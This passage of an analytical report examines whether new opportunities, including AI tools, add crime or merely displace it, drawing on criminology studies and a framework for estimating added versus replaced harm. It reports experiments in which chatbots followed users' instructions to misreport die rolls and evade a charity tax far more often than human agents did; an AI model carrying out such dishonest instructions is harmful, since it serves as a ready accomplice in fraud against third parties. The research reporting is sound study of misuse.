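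Thieves do not seem to have moved to other makes in large numbers. Hyundais and Kias accounted for 21 percent of all American vehicle thefts in 2023 and 14 percent in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Vehicle Thefts Declined Nearly 25% Last Year* (2026). Total thefts fell from about 1.02 million in 2023 to 659,880 in 2025; the 2025 figure is from CollisionWeek's *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Hit Lowest Level in Decades, NICB Reports* (2026). These figures imply that thefts of the two makes fell by 57 percent and thefts of all others by 30 percent. The large fall in other makes suggests a common cause, such as cheaper spare parts as supply chains recovered, and it could have hidden some displacement.

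### Crime harvests

Companies often launch products with little thought for how people might abuse them. Offenders take advantage, and the companies then add protection they could have built in from the start. The British criminologist Ken Pease called this a "crime harvest" in *Crime Futures and Foresight* (2001). The American Hyundais fit this pattern, although Hyundai left out a protection that was already standard elsewhere.

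Mobile phones help test whether a new opportunity adds crime, because they gave robbers something new to take. In *Mobile Phone Theft*, a study for the British Home Office, Harrington and Mayhew (2001) estimated that phones featured in about 8 percent of robberies in England and Wales in 1998/99 and 28 percent two years later. Recorded robberies rose from about 67,000 to 95,000 over the same period. Robberies involving a phone therefore increased by roughly 21,000, and other robberies by about 7,000. This suggests that phone robberies didn't simply replace other robberies, but it doesn't prove that phones led to additional ones. A robber who had always demanded wallets would now often get a phone as well, so his robberies would be counted as phone robberies even if he hadn't changed what he did.

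Phone cloning gives a cleaner result because the opportunity later disappeared. In the 1990s, American criminals copied the identifying codes of other people's mobile phones and sold calls billed to those phones' accounts. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, describe losses of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which nearly vanished once phone companies introduced better technology. They found little sign of criminals switching to the obvious alternative, opening accounts under false names, which took separate work for each account, while phones could be cloned in bulk.

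### Broadband and sex offences

A new channel can also change how many people offend. *Broadband Internet: An Information Superhighway to Sex Crime?* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013) examined a Norwegian public programme that brought broadband to different municipalities at different times between 2000 and 2008. Limited funding determined much of the timing, so the study could compare places that got broadband early with similar places that got it later. It found that internet use substantially increased reports of rape and other sex crimes.

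Broadband could have raised these figures by making victims more willing to report offences, by making it easier for offenders to meet victims, or by exposing people to online material that made some of them more likely to offend. Only the first would leave the true number of offences unchanged. The researchers concluded that at least part of the increase came from a greater tendency to offend, possibly because of pornography, but they inferred this from the pattern of results and could not observe it.

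Research elsewhere has pointed the other way. *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017) estimated the effect of broadband in Germany, where technical quirks of the telephone network delayed access in some municipalities. It found no effect on rape and a fall in child sexual abuse. *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet* (Kendall, 2007) found that reported rape declined as internet access spread across the US states, and suggested that pornography served as a substitute for some offenders. All three studies rely on offences reported to police, so they miss most sexual violence, and they cover years when people used the internet quite differently from today. They don't establish whether internet access generally raises or lowers sex crime.

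### Street and online crime during lockdowns

COVID-19 lockdowns removed opportunities for crime on the street and added them online within a few weeks. Nivette and colleagues (2021), in *A Global Analysis of the Impact of COVID-19 Stay-at-home Restrictions on Crime*, found that police-recorded crime fell by 37 percent on average across 27 cities. The fall varied by place and offence. *Exploring the Effects of COVID-19 Containment Policies on Crime* (2020) found no significant change in vehicle theft in Los Angeles in the first weeks, perhaps because thieves needed transport less but owners at home guarded their parked cars poorly, and the two effects offset each other.

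Online crime rose at the same time. *Empty Streets, Busy Internet* (Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2021) compared British crime reports with forecasts based on earlier trends and found more fraud and cybercrime than expected, though not of every type. There were fewer opportunities for fraud that depended on public events or on meeting the victim.

People who were already committing fraud could have caused the rise in online crime during the pandemic, because more potential victims were shopping online. Later evidence supports this explanation over the alternative that burglars became online fraudsters. In *Offline Crime Bounces Back to Pre-COVID Levels, Cyber Stays High*, Buil-Gil, Zeng and Kemp (2021) found that street crime in Northern Ireland returned to pre-COVID levels while online crime stayed high. If the same people had been moving between the two, online crime should have dropped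 when they returned to the street.

### Did the crime drop move online?

Burglary, car theft and violence have fallen in most rich countries since the 1990s, and some commentators suspect that part of this crime moved online. Caneppele and Aebi (2017), in *Crime Drop or Police Recording Flop?*, argued that police statistics showed the fall in offline crime but little of the growth in online crime, so total crime may have fallen much less than it seemed.

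Farrell and Birks (2018), in *Did Cybercrime Cause the Crime Drop?*, rejected the idea that cybercrime had caused the fall in street crime, because the fall began before most homes had the internet and a teenager who used to steal cars would not easily become a hacker or run an online fraud. Miró-Llinares and Moneva replied in 2019 that the internet might have reduced street crime without turning anyone into a cybercriminal, since young people who spend their evenings playing games at home have fewer chances to get into trouble outside. Farrell and Birks answered that this effect still came too late to have started the decline. The two sides are partly arguing about different claims, since the internet could have deepened the decline without starting it.

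The official crime survey for England and Wales, which asks people about their experiences whether or not they told the police, estimated about 19 million offences in 1995 and 6.3 million in the year to March 2016, a fall of nearly 13 million. The 2016 figure excludes fraud and computer misuse, which the survey had just begun to measure and estimated separately at 5.8 million offences. Even if all of these had replaced street crime, they would account for less than half of the fall. The true share must be smaller, because fraud also existed in 1995, when the survey did not count it, and many frauds come from abroad.

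### Does weak displacement imply strong creation?

The argument that new opportunities must create crime, because removing old ones prevents it, has four steps:

1. When a measure removes an opportunity, most of the offences it prevents do not reappear elsewhere.
2. If offenders do not replace a lost opportunity, that opportunity was a cause of their offences.
3. More of a cause produces more of its effect.
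4. A new opportunity will therefore produce offences that would not otherwise have happened.

The displacement reviews and the coal-gas case support the starting point, with terrorism as the main exception. It is also reasonable to call opportunity a cause, if "cause" means only that the offences would not have happened without it, given the people and circumstances of the time. The claim that more of a cause produces more of its effect is less secure. It is nearly certain to hold if someone restores the same opportunity to the same people, since returning poisonous gas to every British kitchen would presumably have brought back many of the suicides. But a different opportunity, added to those that already exist, may have a much smaller effect.

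Saturation is one reason. Suppose that 100 people in a town would take a car for the night if they knew an easy way to do it. The first easy method to become public adds 100 thieves, but a second adds none, because everyone who was willing already has a method. Rollins's estimates fit such a limit. The effect of the videos grew for about eight months and then levelled off, perhaps because most of the people they could tempt had already seen them. For the same reason, the first chatbot that can write a convincing scam message may add far more fraud than the tenth.

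Offenders also have limited time. If a thief goes out four nights a month whatever happens, a car that is easier to steal changes what he steals but not how often. The Hyundai and Kia figures suggest that few of the new thefts came from people with such a fixed routine, since thefts of other makes hardly fell where the videos had the most influence. Professional fraudsters are more likely to be working as much as they can already. But a tool that saves time lets them commit more fraud in the same hours, provided they can find enough victims and don't stop once they reach a fixed target.

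Defenders also respond. Milwaukee announced free steering wheel locks in July 2021, and Shapiro reports that Hyundai and Kia thefts in the area fell by 33 percent the following year while surging elsewhere. A study that measured only the first few months of a new opportunity would therefore overstate its lasting effect. But the response can be slow when the people who could fix the problem don't suffer from it. More than two years passed between the first thefts in Milwaukee and the software update. At the end of 2024, cars eligible for the update still had about ten theft claims a year per 1,000 insured, several times the national average. Jobanputra and colleagues cite a forecast that thefts of these models in Los Angeles will stay elevated for at least two decades.

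## Who takes up a new opportunity: existing offenders or newcomers?

The extra thefts of Hyundais and Kias could have come from experienced car thieves or from teenagers who had never stolen anything. Theories of crime differ on which to expect. In *A General Theory of Crime*, Gottfredson and Hirschi (1990) argue that a lack of self-control is the essential element of criminality. In their view, some people give in to immediate temptation much more readily than others, largely because of how their parents raised them, and the difference lasts into adult life. This is a propensity theory, which places the cause of crime mainly in the person.

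Felson and Clarke put at least as much weight on the setting. They point out that nobody can commit a crime without the physical opportunity, while many people from uncaring homes never offend. They conclude that opportunity is as much a "root cause" of crime as any personal trait. But a necessary condition for crime can still explain little about who offends, since nearly everyone has the opportunity to steal from a shop and most people don't.

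Experiments on temptation support their view better. In the 1920s, American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins from puzzles. Most were dishonest some of the time, and only a few resisted every temptation. Other researchers dropped stamped, addressed letters in the street and found that people were less likely to post the ones that contained money. Minor dishonesty is common, but people who commit it may never commit a serious crime.

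If propensity to offend matters most, a new tool should mainly attract people who already break rules. They might do more harm with it, but the number of offenders should barely change, and those who lose the tool should go back to older methods. If opportunity matters most, the tool should also attract people with no history of offending, and many of them should stop if they lose access to it.

A new opportunity could attract both existing offenders and newcomers. According to the psychologist Moffitt, a small group of males behave antisocially from early childhood into adulthood, while a much larger group do so mainly as adolescents. A tool that teenagers can easily get might therefore bring in many people who misuse it for a few years and then stop.

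### Predatory, mundane and provoked offenders

*Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) describes three types of offender to work out which preventive measures would stop each. The types are simplified, and a real person can fit more than one. The types make it possible to predict who would replace a lost tool and who would give up.

A predatory offender has already decided to commit a certain kind of crime and has few scruples about it. He looks for good opportunities, so the measures most likely to stop him are those that make the crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. A professional romance scammer who lost his chatbot would look for a substitute, but if the substitute were slower, he might defraud fewer people. Taking a tool away from even a committed offender may therefore prevent some harm.

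A mundane offender is a mostly law-abiding person who commits offences he can excuse to himself, such as padding an expense claim or driving home drunk. Cornish and Clarke think his readiness to offend is always provisional, so a clear rule or an appeal to his conscience may stop him even at the last moment. He might let an AI system exaggerate an insurance claim because this feels like routine paperwork. Without the system, he would have to invent the losses himself and might decide not to. He would probably carry on if he found another system that made the lie feel just as routine.

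A provoked offender reacts to an insult, a threat or pressure from other people. He might make a fake nude of a former partner on the evening of a humiliating argument. Without an app for this, he might calm down before he found another way to do it, or he might do something worse, such as go to her house and attack her. Taking away a tool can therefore prevent harm by some provoked offenders and lead others to commit a more serious crime.

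Cornish and Clarke also describe beginners as unskilled, weakly motivated and easily dissuaded, and warn that they may not be among the more serious or persistent offenders. If AI brings in many beginners, simple safeguards might stop a large share of them while preventing a much smaller share of the harm. The safeguards could prevent more harm than this suggests if some of those beginners would otherwise have become persistent offenders.

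### Does an easy first crime lead to others?

In their 2015 "debut crime" hypothesis, the criminologists Farrell, Laycock and Tilley proposed that criminal careers usually start with minor offences, particularly less serious thefts, so when better security makes these harder, fewer adolescents start offending and fewer go on to other crimes. In American arrest data from 1980 to 2010, they found that offending had fallen most among adolescents, while people in their forties were offending at higher rates than people of that age had at the peak of the crime wave. They suggested that the older group had formed the habit of offending when crime was easy.

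Payne, Brown and Broadhurst (2018), in *Where have all the young offenders gone?*, followed everyone born in the Australian state of New South Wales in 1984 and in 1994. By age 21, 9.5 percent of the older group had at least one proven offence, compared with 4.8 percent of the younger group. The share with a proven vehicle theft fell by 59 percent. Occasional offenders accounted for most of the change. The share of people with a single offence fell by more than half, while the share with five or more fell by about 30 percent, from 2.2 to 1.5 percent.

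A fixed criminal minority would not have halved in ten years. Payne and colleagues suggest that the results could still fit a propensity theory if parents had become better at teaching self-control. But the two groups offended at almost the same rate until age 14, then diverged. Better upbringing should have reduced offending at younger ages too, although so few young children had proven offences that a reduction would have been hard to see.

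Car security can't explain the whole fall either. The share of people with a proven drink-driving offence fell by 49 percent, and immobilisers don't stop people from driving their own cars drunk. Oberwittler and Svensson (2025) make a broader objection in *The International Youth Crime Drop*, reviewing evidence that risky behaviour other than crime also declined among young people in many countries. In surveys from the United States, Sweden and Finland, declines in teenage drinking and unstructured time with friends best predicted the fall in youth crime. They find changes in daily routines a more plausible explanation than security devices.

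These surveys don't prove that staying at home caused the decline, but teenagers who spend their evenings at home do have fewer opportunities to steal a car or get into a fight. They may have more opportunities to misuse AI, which they can do at home. If the debut crime hypothesis is right, some teenagers who try an easy form of online fraud would move on to other offences, and they could keep offending after that fraud is no longer possible.

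### Do cyber-offenders resemble other offenders?

If hackers were traditional offenders using a new tool, the same circumstances should keep both groups from offending. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Dutch police and population records from 2000 to 2012. The data covered 870 adults whom the police had suspected of cybercrime and 1.14 million suspected of traditional crime. The study defined cybercrime as offences that cannot exist without computers, such as hacking and spreading malware, and counted online fraud as traditional crime.

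The researchers compared each person's offending in different years, for example in years with a job and years without one. This removes the influence of any trait that stays the same throughout a person's life, including a fixed level of self-control. People were less likely to commit cybercrime or traditional crime in years when they lived with a partner. They were also less likely to commit traditional crime in years when they had a job or were studying. The estimates pointed towards more cybercrime in those years, but they were not statistically significant.

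Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues suggest that jobs and courses can provide the knowledge and network access that cybercrime requires. Coworkers may also not notice or understand what an offender is doing on his computer. This makes it less likely that cyber-offenders are just the usual offenders with new equipment, but the evidence has two serious limits. Police identify very few hackers, and the ones they identify may be unusual. Everyone in the study had also been a suspect at least once, so it can't show how many law-abiding people a new opportunity would tempt.

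Cyber-offenders also seem to depend less on criminal friends. In *Do cyber-birds flock together?*, Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and Van Gelder compared 344 Dutch offenders with 1,131 of their most important social contacts. Offenders resembled their contacts less in cybercrime than in traditional crime. This may be because people can learn to hack online, without a friend to teach them. A chatbot that answers technical questions could make such a friend even less necessary.

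Most of these offenders learned their skills before chatbots could write code, so people who take up hacking with AI may differ from them. Posts on criminal forums are more direct evidence about these novices.

### Cheating through a machine

AI could also create newcomers without teaching them anything, by making dishonesty feel more acceptable. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on this. In the basic task, participants reported ten rolls of a die and earned the number they reported, in cents, for each roll. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

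In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple computer program do it. Those who used the program gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
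| Examples | Trained the program on a choice of honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheated more when they instructed the AI through examples or goals because they never had to spell out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell himself that he only stated a preference. People who wrote rules had no such excuse, but they also cheated more than people who reported in person, perhaps because delegating a lie is easier. The researchers had not expected this result.

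The low figure for the dial depends partly on a strict definition of honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so a participant who set it one notch away counted as a partial cheat. The strict definition is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead. Changing the dial's labels also made little difference.

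In a second experiment, 596 people could choose whether to use the program, and another 205 had to report the rolls themselves. About half of those with a choice used the program, regardless of how they could instruct it, and their honesty rates were close to those in the table. The first experiment is better evidence about cause, because dishonest people could not opt into using the program.

Random assignment also gives a good estimate of what similar people would have done without the machine, which crime figures almost never provide. About 5 percent would have cheated anyway. With the dial, about 85 percent cheated, so roughly 80 of every 100 participants were newcomers to cheating in this task. The increase can't have come from a new skill, since anyone can report a six.

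### Chatbots and human accomplices

The effect on the user was much weaker when people gave the AI instructions in words, as most people do. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions telling a human and a chatbot how to report the rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. People did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human.

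The bigger difference was in how often the instructions were followed. The researchers recruited 975 people to act on them and paid them more if they complied. When the instructions called for full cheating, these people complied only about 40 percent of the time. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 percent of the time. Someone with a compliant chatbot doesn't need to find a human accomplice, which may mean asking several people, each of whom might report him.

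The researchers repeated the test with a tax game, in which participants earned money and then declared their income. A 35 percent tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross. Users told the chatbot to declare 83 percent of their income, compared with 85 percent when they instructed a human. When told to declare nothing, the machines obeyed 61 percent of the time and the humans 26 percent, while both declared everything 35 percent of the time. Many of the humans compromised by declaring part of the income, which prevented some of the cheating.

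Warnings reduced the models' cheating, but the size of the effect depended on the warning's wording and placement. In the die-roll task, a general reminder about fairness did little to stop the three newer models from cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. All four models are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

How far these results apply to crime depends on the offence. Earlier research found that people who cheat in die-roll tasks are also more likely to dodge fares, break school rules and deceive customers, but that doesn't mean a dial would increase fraud as much as it increased lying about dice. Participants could gain at most 25 cents, they faced no punishment, and the die-roll task had no obvious victim. A larger reward might tempt more people to cheat, while the prospect of prison or of ruining someone would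 deter many of them.

The results probably apply best to mundane offences that a person can request without describing them. Köbis and colleagues mention a writing tool that turned users' vague guidance into detailed but false customer reviews, and American regulators took action against its maker. Someone might similarly ask an AI system to get him the biggest possible tax refund and not look closely at how it does this. A romance scammer has much less room for self-deception, because he has to take money from a person he has courted.

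People also have to want to use the machine. After both doing the tasks and delegating them, 74 percent of participants in both the die-roll and the tax experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Even most of those who had cheated said this.

### What keeps people from offending

A tool can bring in newcomers by lowering three barriers:

- **Skill** stops people who want to commit an offence but don't know how.
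- **Effort** stops people who know how but don't think it is worth the trouble.
- **Conscience** stops people who could do it easily but think it is wrong.

These barriers can multiply each other's effects. Suppose 1,000 people in a town want the money from a certain fraud. One in ten has the skill, half would take the trouble, and one in ten would feel able to justify it. If these traits are unrelated, five people commit the fraud. A tool that removes only the effort raises the number to ten, while one that removes only the need for skill raises it to 50. If the second tool also makes the fraud feel acceptable to everyone, the number rises to 500. The same improvement can therefore add few offenders or many, depending on which other barriers remain.

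A tool is less likely to supply a motive. Cornish and Clarke argue that situations rarely create a motive in someone who had none, and usually act on needs and desires the person already has. There are exceptions. The Kia videos turned theft into a contest, and a powerful new tool may make people curious about what it can do. In a summary of her research for CEP, a European probation organisation, Weulen Kranenbarg suggests helping cyber-offenders satisfy their curiosity in legitimate ways.

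How many newcomers a tool can create therefore depends on how many people already want what it offers. Many people want easy money, and a pupil who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate may only be motivated by curiosity or a wish to impress friends. Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers. Lowering the same three barriers could add many offenders in the first two cases and hardly any in the last, although even one additional offender of that kind could do enormous harm.

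## How can added harm be separated from replaced harm in numbers?

To measure how much harm AI adds, researchers have to compare all the harm that occurs, whether or not it involves AI, with the harm that would have occurred if AI had not existed. The number of newcomers alone doesn't measure this difference.

Call the harm that would have occurred without AI H0. Let A be the harm that people cause with AI, and U the harm that they still cause without it. Total harm is A + U, so:

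Added harm = A + U − H0

Meanwhile, harm done without AI has fallen from H0 to U. This fall, H0 − U, is the replaced harm. Added and replaced harm sum to A, so the replacement ratio is the replaced part divided by A:

Replacement ratio = (H0 − U) / A

Suppose a country would have had 1,000 frauds in a year without AI. It has 1,300, and offenders used AI in 500 of them. The other 800 were committed without AI, which is 200 fewer than expected. So 200 of the AI-assisted frauds replaced frauds that would have happened anyway, and 300 are added. The ratio of replacement frauds to all AI-assisted frauds is 200/500, or 0.4. Like the weighted displacement quotient, this ratio compares a change in one kind of crime with a change in another.

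Investigators can try to count the 1,300 frauds and the 500 that involved AI, but they can only estimate the 1,000 that would have happened without AI. The table shows how much the answer depends on that estimate if the other two figures stay the same.

| Frauds expected without AI (H0) | Added frauds | Replaced frauds | Replacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 400 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.4 |
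| 1,100 | 200 | 300 | 0.6 |
| 1,200 | 100 | 400 | 0.8 |

Raising the baseline by 10 percent, from 1,000 to 1,100, cuts the number of added frauds by a third. The estimate is even more sensitive to the baseline when AI is involved in a small share of cases. If offenders had used AI in 50 of the 1,300 frauds, a baseline of 1,250 would mean all 50 were added, and a baseline of 1,300 would mean none were.

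The ratio can also fall outside the range from zero to one. It is negative if AI also increases the harm done without it. If the baseline were 700 frauds, AI would have added 600, which is more than the 500 that involved it, and the ratio would be −0.2. This could happen if AI-assisted fraud kept investigators so busy that they caught fewer other fraudsters. Rollins estimated that the Kia videos also increased thefts of other makes, which corresponds to the same ratio.

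A ratio above one means that total harm fell. If the baseline were 1,400 frauds, the ratio would be 1.2, and there would be 100 fewer frauds than without AI. This could happen if offenders switched to AI methods that work less well, or if AI helped defenders.

Defensive uses of AI can distort the ratio even when it looks normal. Suppose that, in the original example, banks' AI filters stopped 100 of the frauds that people would have committed by hand. The formula counts those frauds as replaced, although no offender switched to AI in those cases. To isolate the effect of misuse, the baseline should be a world in which banks have AI and offenders don't. That world would have 900 frauds, so misuse added 400, while AI as a whole added 300.

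### What a count of AI cases can't show

A count of "AI-enabled" cases estimates A. It doesn't measure added or replaced harm, because a count of 500 AI-assisted frauds is consistent with every row of the table.

Better detection of AI would not solve this, because added harm depends only on the total and the baseline, not on how investigators label the cases. If they recognised only 300 of the 500 AI-assisted frauds, they would record 1,000 frauds without AI and calculate a replacement ratio of zero instead of 0.4, but the number of added frauds would still be 300. Correcting the labels would correct the ratio only if the baseline was also right.

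About 2 percent of the 1,008,597 complaints the FBI received in 2025 were related to AI, according to figures from PPC Land, a trade news site. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI has said its AI figures could be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote to them. But some complaints could mention AI only because the fraudster was selling shares in an imaginary AI company.

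Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025, and the AI-related losses equal about a fifth of that rise. AI could account for at most that fifth if the count of AI-related losses were complete and AI had no effect on other fraud, but the count is probably far from complete.

### Why harm matters as well as cases

AI-related complaints to the FBI involved an average loss of about $40,000, twice the average for other complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and such scams tend to be expensive with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles what a victim loses.

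The replacement ratio can be very different in money than in cases if AI-assisted frauds cause larger or smaller average losses than other frauds. If each fraud without AI in the invented country costs its victim $2,000, the baseline loss is $2 million. If AI-assisted frauds cost $4,000 each, total losses rise to $3.6 million and the ratio in money is 0.2, half the ratio in cases. If they cost only $500 each, total losses fall to $1.85 million, even though there are 30 percent more frauds, and the ratio in money is 1.6.

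Identity theft cases in the United States have risen while the cost per victim has fallen. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) used American identity theft surveys to estimate the cost of victims' financial losses, lost time and health care. The cost per victim fell from about $1,110 in 2008 to about $245 in 2016 and 2018. The national cost stayed high because there were so many victims, 23.9 million in the most recent survey.

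### Four factors

Researchers can learn more about how AI adds harm by splitting the total into four factors:

Harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this split to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One of its scenarios covers attacks on small and medium-sized companies through flaws in software that anyone can reach over the internet. The researchers estimate that, without AI, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts per year, succeed 6.4 percent of the time and cause about $0.8 million in damage per success, for a total of about $102 million a year.

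These inputs are rough. The researchers assumed that 700 groups rent ransomware from its developers, then narrowed these to 10 by size, targets and methods. They thought the true final number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises the number of groups to 12, the attempts per group to 250 and the chance of success to 8 percent. Damage rises by 88 percent, to $192 million. No single factor has grown by more than a quarter, but the total grows much more because the factors are multiplied together.

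This makes it hard to say how much of the extra $90 million is due to each factor. The additional groups alone would have added about $20 million, and each of the other two changes alone about $26 million. The remaining $18 million or so arises only because the changes happened together. The researchers divide such increases using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. They apply these to the logarithm of the damage, which turns multiplication into addition. In the invented case, this method would attribute 29 percent of the increase to the number of groups and about 35.5 percent each to attempts and success.

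Newcomers raise the number of actors, while intensification raises the other three factors. But not every additional actor is a newcomer. One argument among the study's experts was that existing ransomware groups might switch to this type of attack from other methods or targets. The attacks they gave up would then have to be subtracted from the total, or the switch would look like added harm.

Newcomers can also hide intensification by lowering the average chance of success. If 10 novice groups with a 1.6 percent chance joined the 10 experienced groups, the average would fall from 6.4 to 4 percent. Attackers would seem to have become less skilled, although none had got worse and damage had risen by a quarter. Calculating damage separately for novice and experienced groups avoids this mistake.

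### The cyber-risk models of December 2025

The ransomware scenario is one of nine in the study. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to state spies who steal missile designs. For each one, the researchers first estimated the damage without AI, mostly using data from before criminals widely used AI. They then estimated how the four factors would change if attackers had unrestricted access to AI.

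The researchers asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, then estimate how many groups would attack, how often they would try and how likely they would be to succeed. The tasks came from two benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine estimated the effects of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, and revised their figures after a group discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different specialities. They then drew many random samples from the estimates to calculate a range of possible damage for each scenario.

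The AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, in which attackers use messages to trick people. None of the four factors dominated overall, and a factor that drove the increase in one scenario often made little difference in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the most important factor. If this is right, AI adds harm both by attracting more attackers and by making each one more dangerous.

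Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but the method may have produced part of the fall. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which removed some of the very high values that pull up an average.

In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates alone ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year.

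Some human experts doubted that better technical tools would bring in many new ransomware groups. They thought the hardest part for newcomers was being accepted by an established ransomware service, one of which had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, publicly available ransomware.

The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They did not model how defenders would respond, and they assumed that attackers could get around any safeguards, so the estimates may be too high. But AI has also improved since the study, whose "state of the art" model solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it attempted. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the best score at about 93 percent and rejects Cybench as an indicator because it left so little room for improvement.

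To work out risk thresholds, Anterola and colleagues subtract the baseline harm from the harm with AI for each type of attack and add up the differences. This gives the same answer as the formula for added harm if the sum includes types of attack that become rarer because offenders abandon them. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative assumptions.

### Estimating what would have happened without AI

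All these calculations need a baseline, and for cybercrime even the present total is uncertain. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates and combined victim surveys with figures for security spending. They estimated damages at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. AI could increase that estimate by 20 percent, or $100 billion, and the total would still be within the interval. They conclude that the data are too incomplete to show such an increase directly.

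A change in misuse can be easier to measure than the total. If the share of fraud victims who report it stays at 10 percent, a 20 percent rise in fraud will produce a 20 percent rise in reports, even though most cases remain hidden. But reports would rise by the same amount if fraud stayed constant and the share of victims who reported it went from 10 to 12 percent.

Researchers can approach the missing baseline in at least five ways, each with its own bias.

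| Method | How it helps estimate harm without AI | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after series | Extends the trend from before an AI release | Other things change at the same time |
| Comparison groups | Uses places or people with less access to AI | Offenders and tools cross between groups |
| Staggered releases | Uses places still waiting for a tool | Companies choose where to release first |
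| Black-market prices | Shows whether criminal services have become scarcer or more plentiful | Supply and demand both affect prices |
| Offender interviews | Asks what offenders would have done without AI | Those interviewed may be untypical or wrong about themselves |

A **before-and-after series** is simple when there is a clear starting date, such as ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The result depends on how the researcher extends the old trend. Suppose fraud in the invented country stood at 1,000 cases a year just before AI arrived and had been growing by 100 a year. Continuing that growth gives a baseline of 1,100 and 200 added frauds, while assuming no growth gives 300 added frauds. Gradual effects are especially hard to detect this way, because a slow rise as offenders learn to use AI looks much like an ordinary trend.

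**Comparison groups** can account for changes that affect everyone, such as a recession. Suppose fraud rises from 1,000 to 1,300 cases in a country with a chatbot and from 1,000 to 1,100 in a similar country that blocks it. The difference suggests that the chatbot added 200 frauds. But if people got around the block and used the chatbot to commit the extra 100 frauds in the second country, it added 300 in the first. The comparison can also overstate the added harm if scammers switch from the second country to the first, just as thieves who switched makes could have inflated Rollins's first comparison.

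In online fraud, the offender and the victim are often in different countries, so a researcher who compares victims' countries may learn little about offenders' access to AI.

**Staggered releases** let researchers compare how crime changes in places that get a tool with how it changes in places still waiting for it. The Norwegian broadband study used this design. However, an AI company is likely to start in large, rich markets, where fraud may already be growing faster. The gaps between releases may also be too short for a difference in crime to appear, and people in the waiting countries may find ways to use the tool early.

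**Black-market prices** can reveal changes that victims never report. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* cites prices of about $50 to $250 a month for services that disguise malicious software from antivirus programs. If AI made these services easier to provide, their price should fall and sales should rise. If AI attracted new criminals who needed the services, both price and sales should rise. A falling price alone could mean either growing supply or shrinking demand, and researchers rarely see how much criminals sell. Even good price data would show the direction of a change more clearly than the number of added crimes.

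**Offender interviews** come closest to estimating the replacement ratio directly. If 40 of 100 people who used AI for fraud would have committed the same fraud without AI, the ratio, counted in cases, is about 0.4. But the offenders researchers can find have often been caught by the police, so skilled offenders may be missing. Some may blame the tool for their offending, and others may exaggerate what they could have done without it. Interviews also miss replacement between offenders, since a newcomer can't know whether another scammer would have defrauded the same victim.

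Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching other signs, including AI-written code in malicious software, discussion of AI on criminal forums and changes in employment at fraud operations. Code and forum posts mainly show how much offenders use AI. Researchers could learn more about replacement from employment if they could also track how much money the operations take. A scam compound that halves its staff but takes the same amount from victims has probably used AI to save labour without adding harm.

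## Has AI brought new people into cybercrime or helped those already there?

Posts on criminal forums can show who finds AI useful, though not how much harm it adds. The most extensive study of them so far is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). It uses the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels where people discuss hacking, fraud and other ways to make money online. The researchers searched the archive for AI terms and kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

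Hughes and colleagues read about 3,200 of these threads closely. They drew 300 at random from different forums and periods and another 300 from across the main topics. A language model picked the remaining 2,603 as relevant to coding with AI. Those threads were long, detailed and full of talk about AI coding, and the researchers warn that reading only those would give a wholly misleading picture. In the other two samples, such talk was much rarer and people used AI for a wider range of things.

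### Time saved for people with skills

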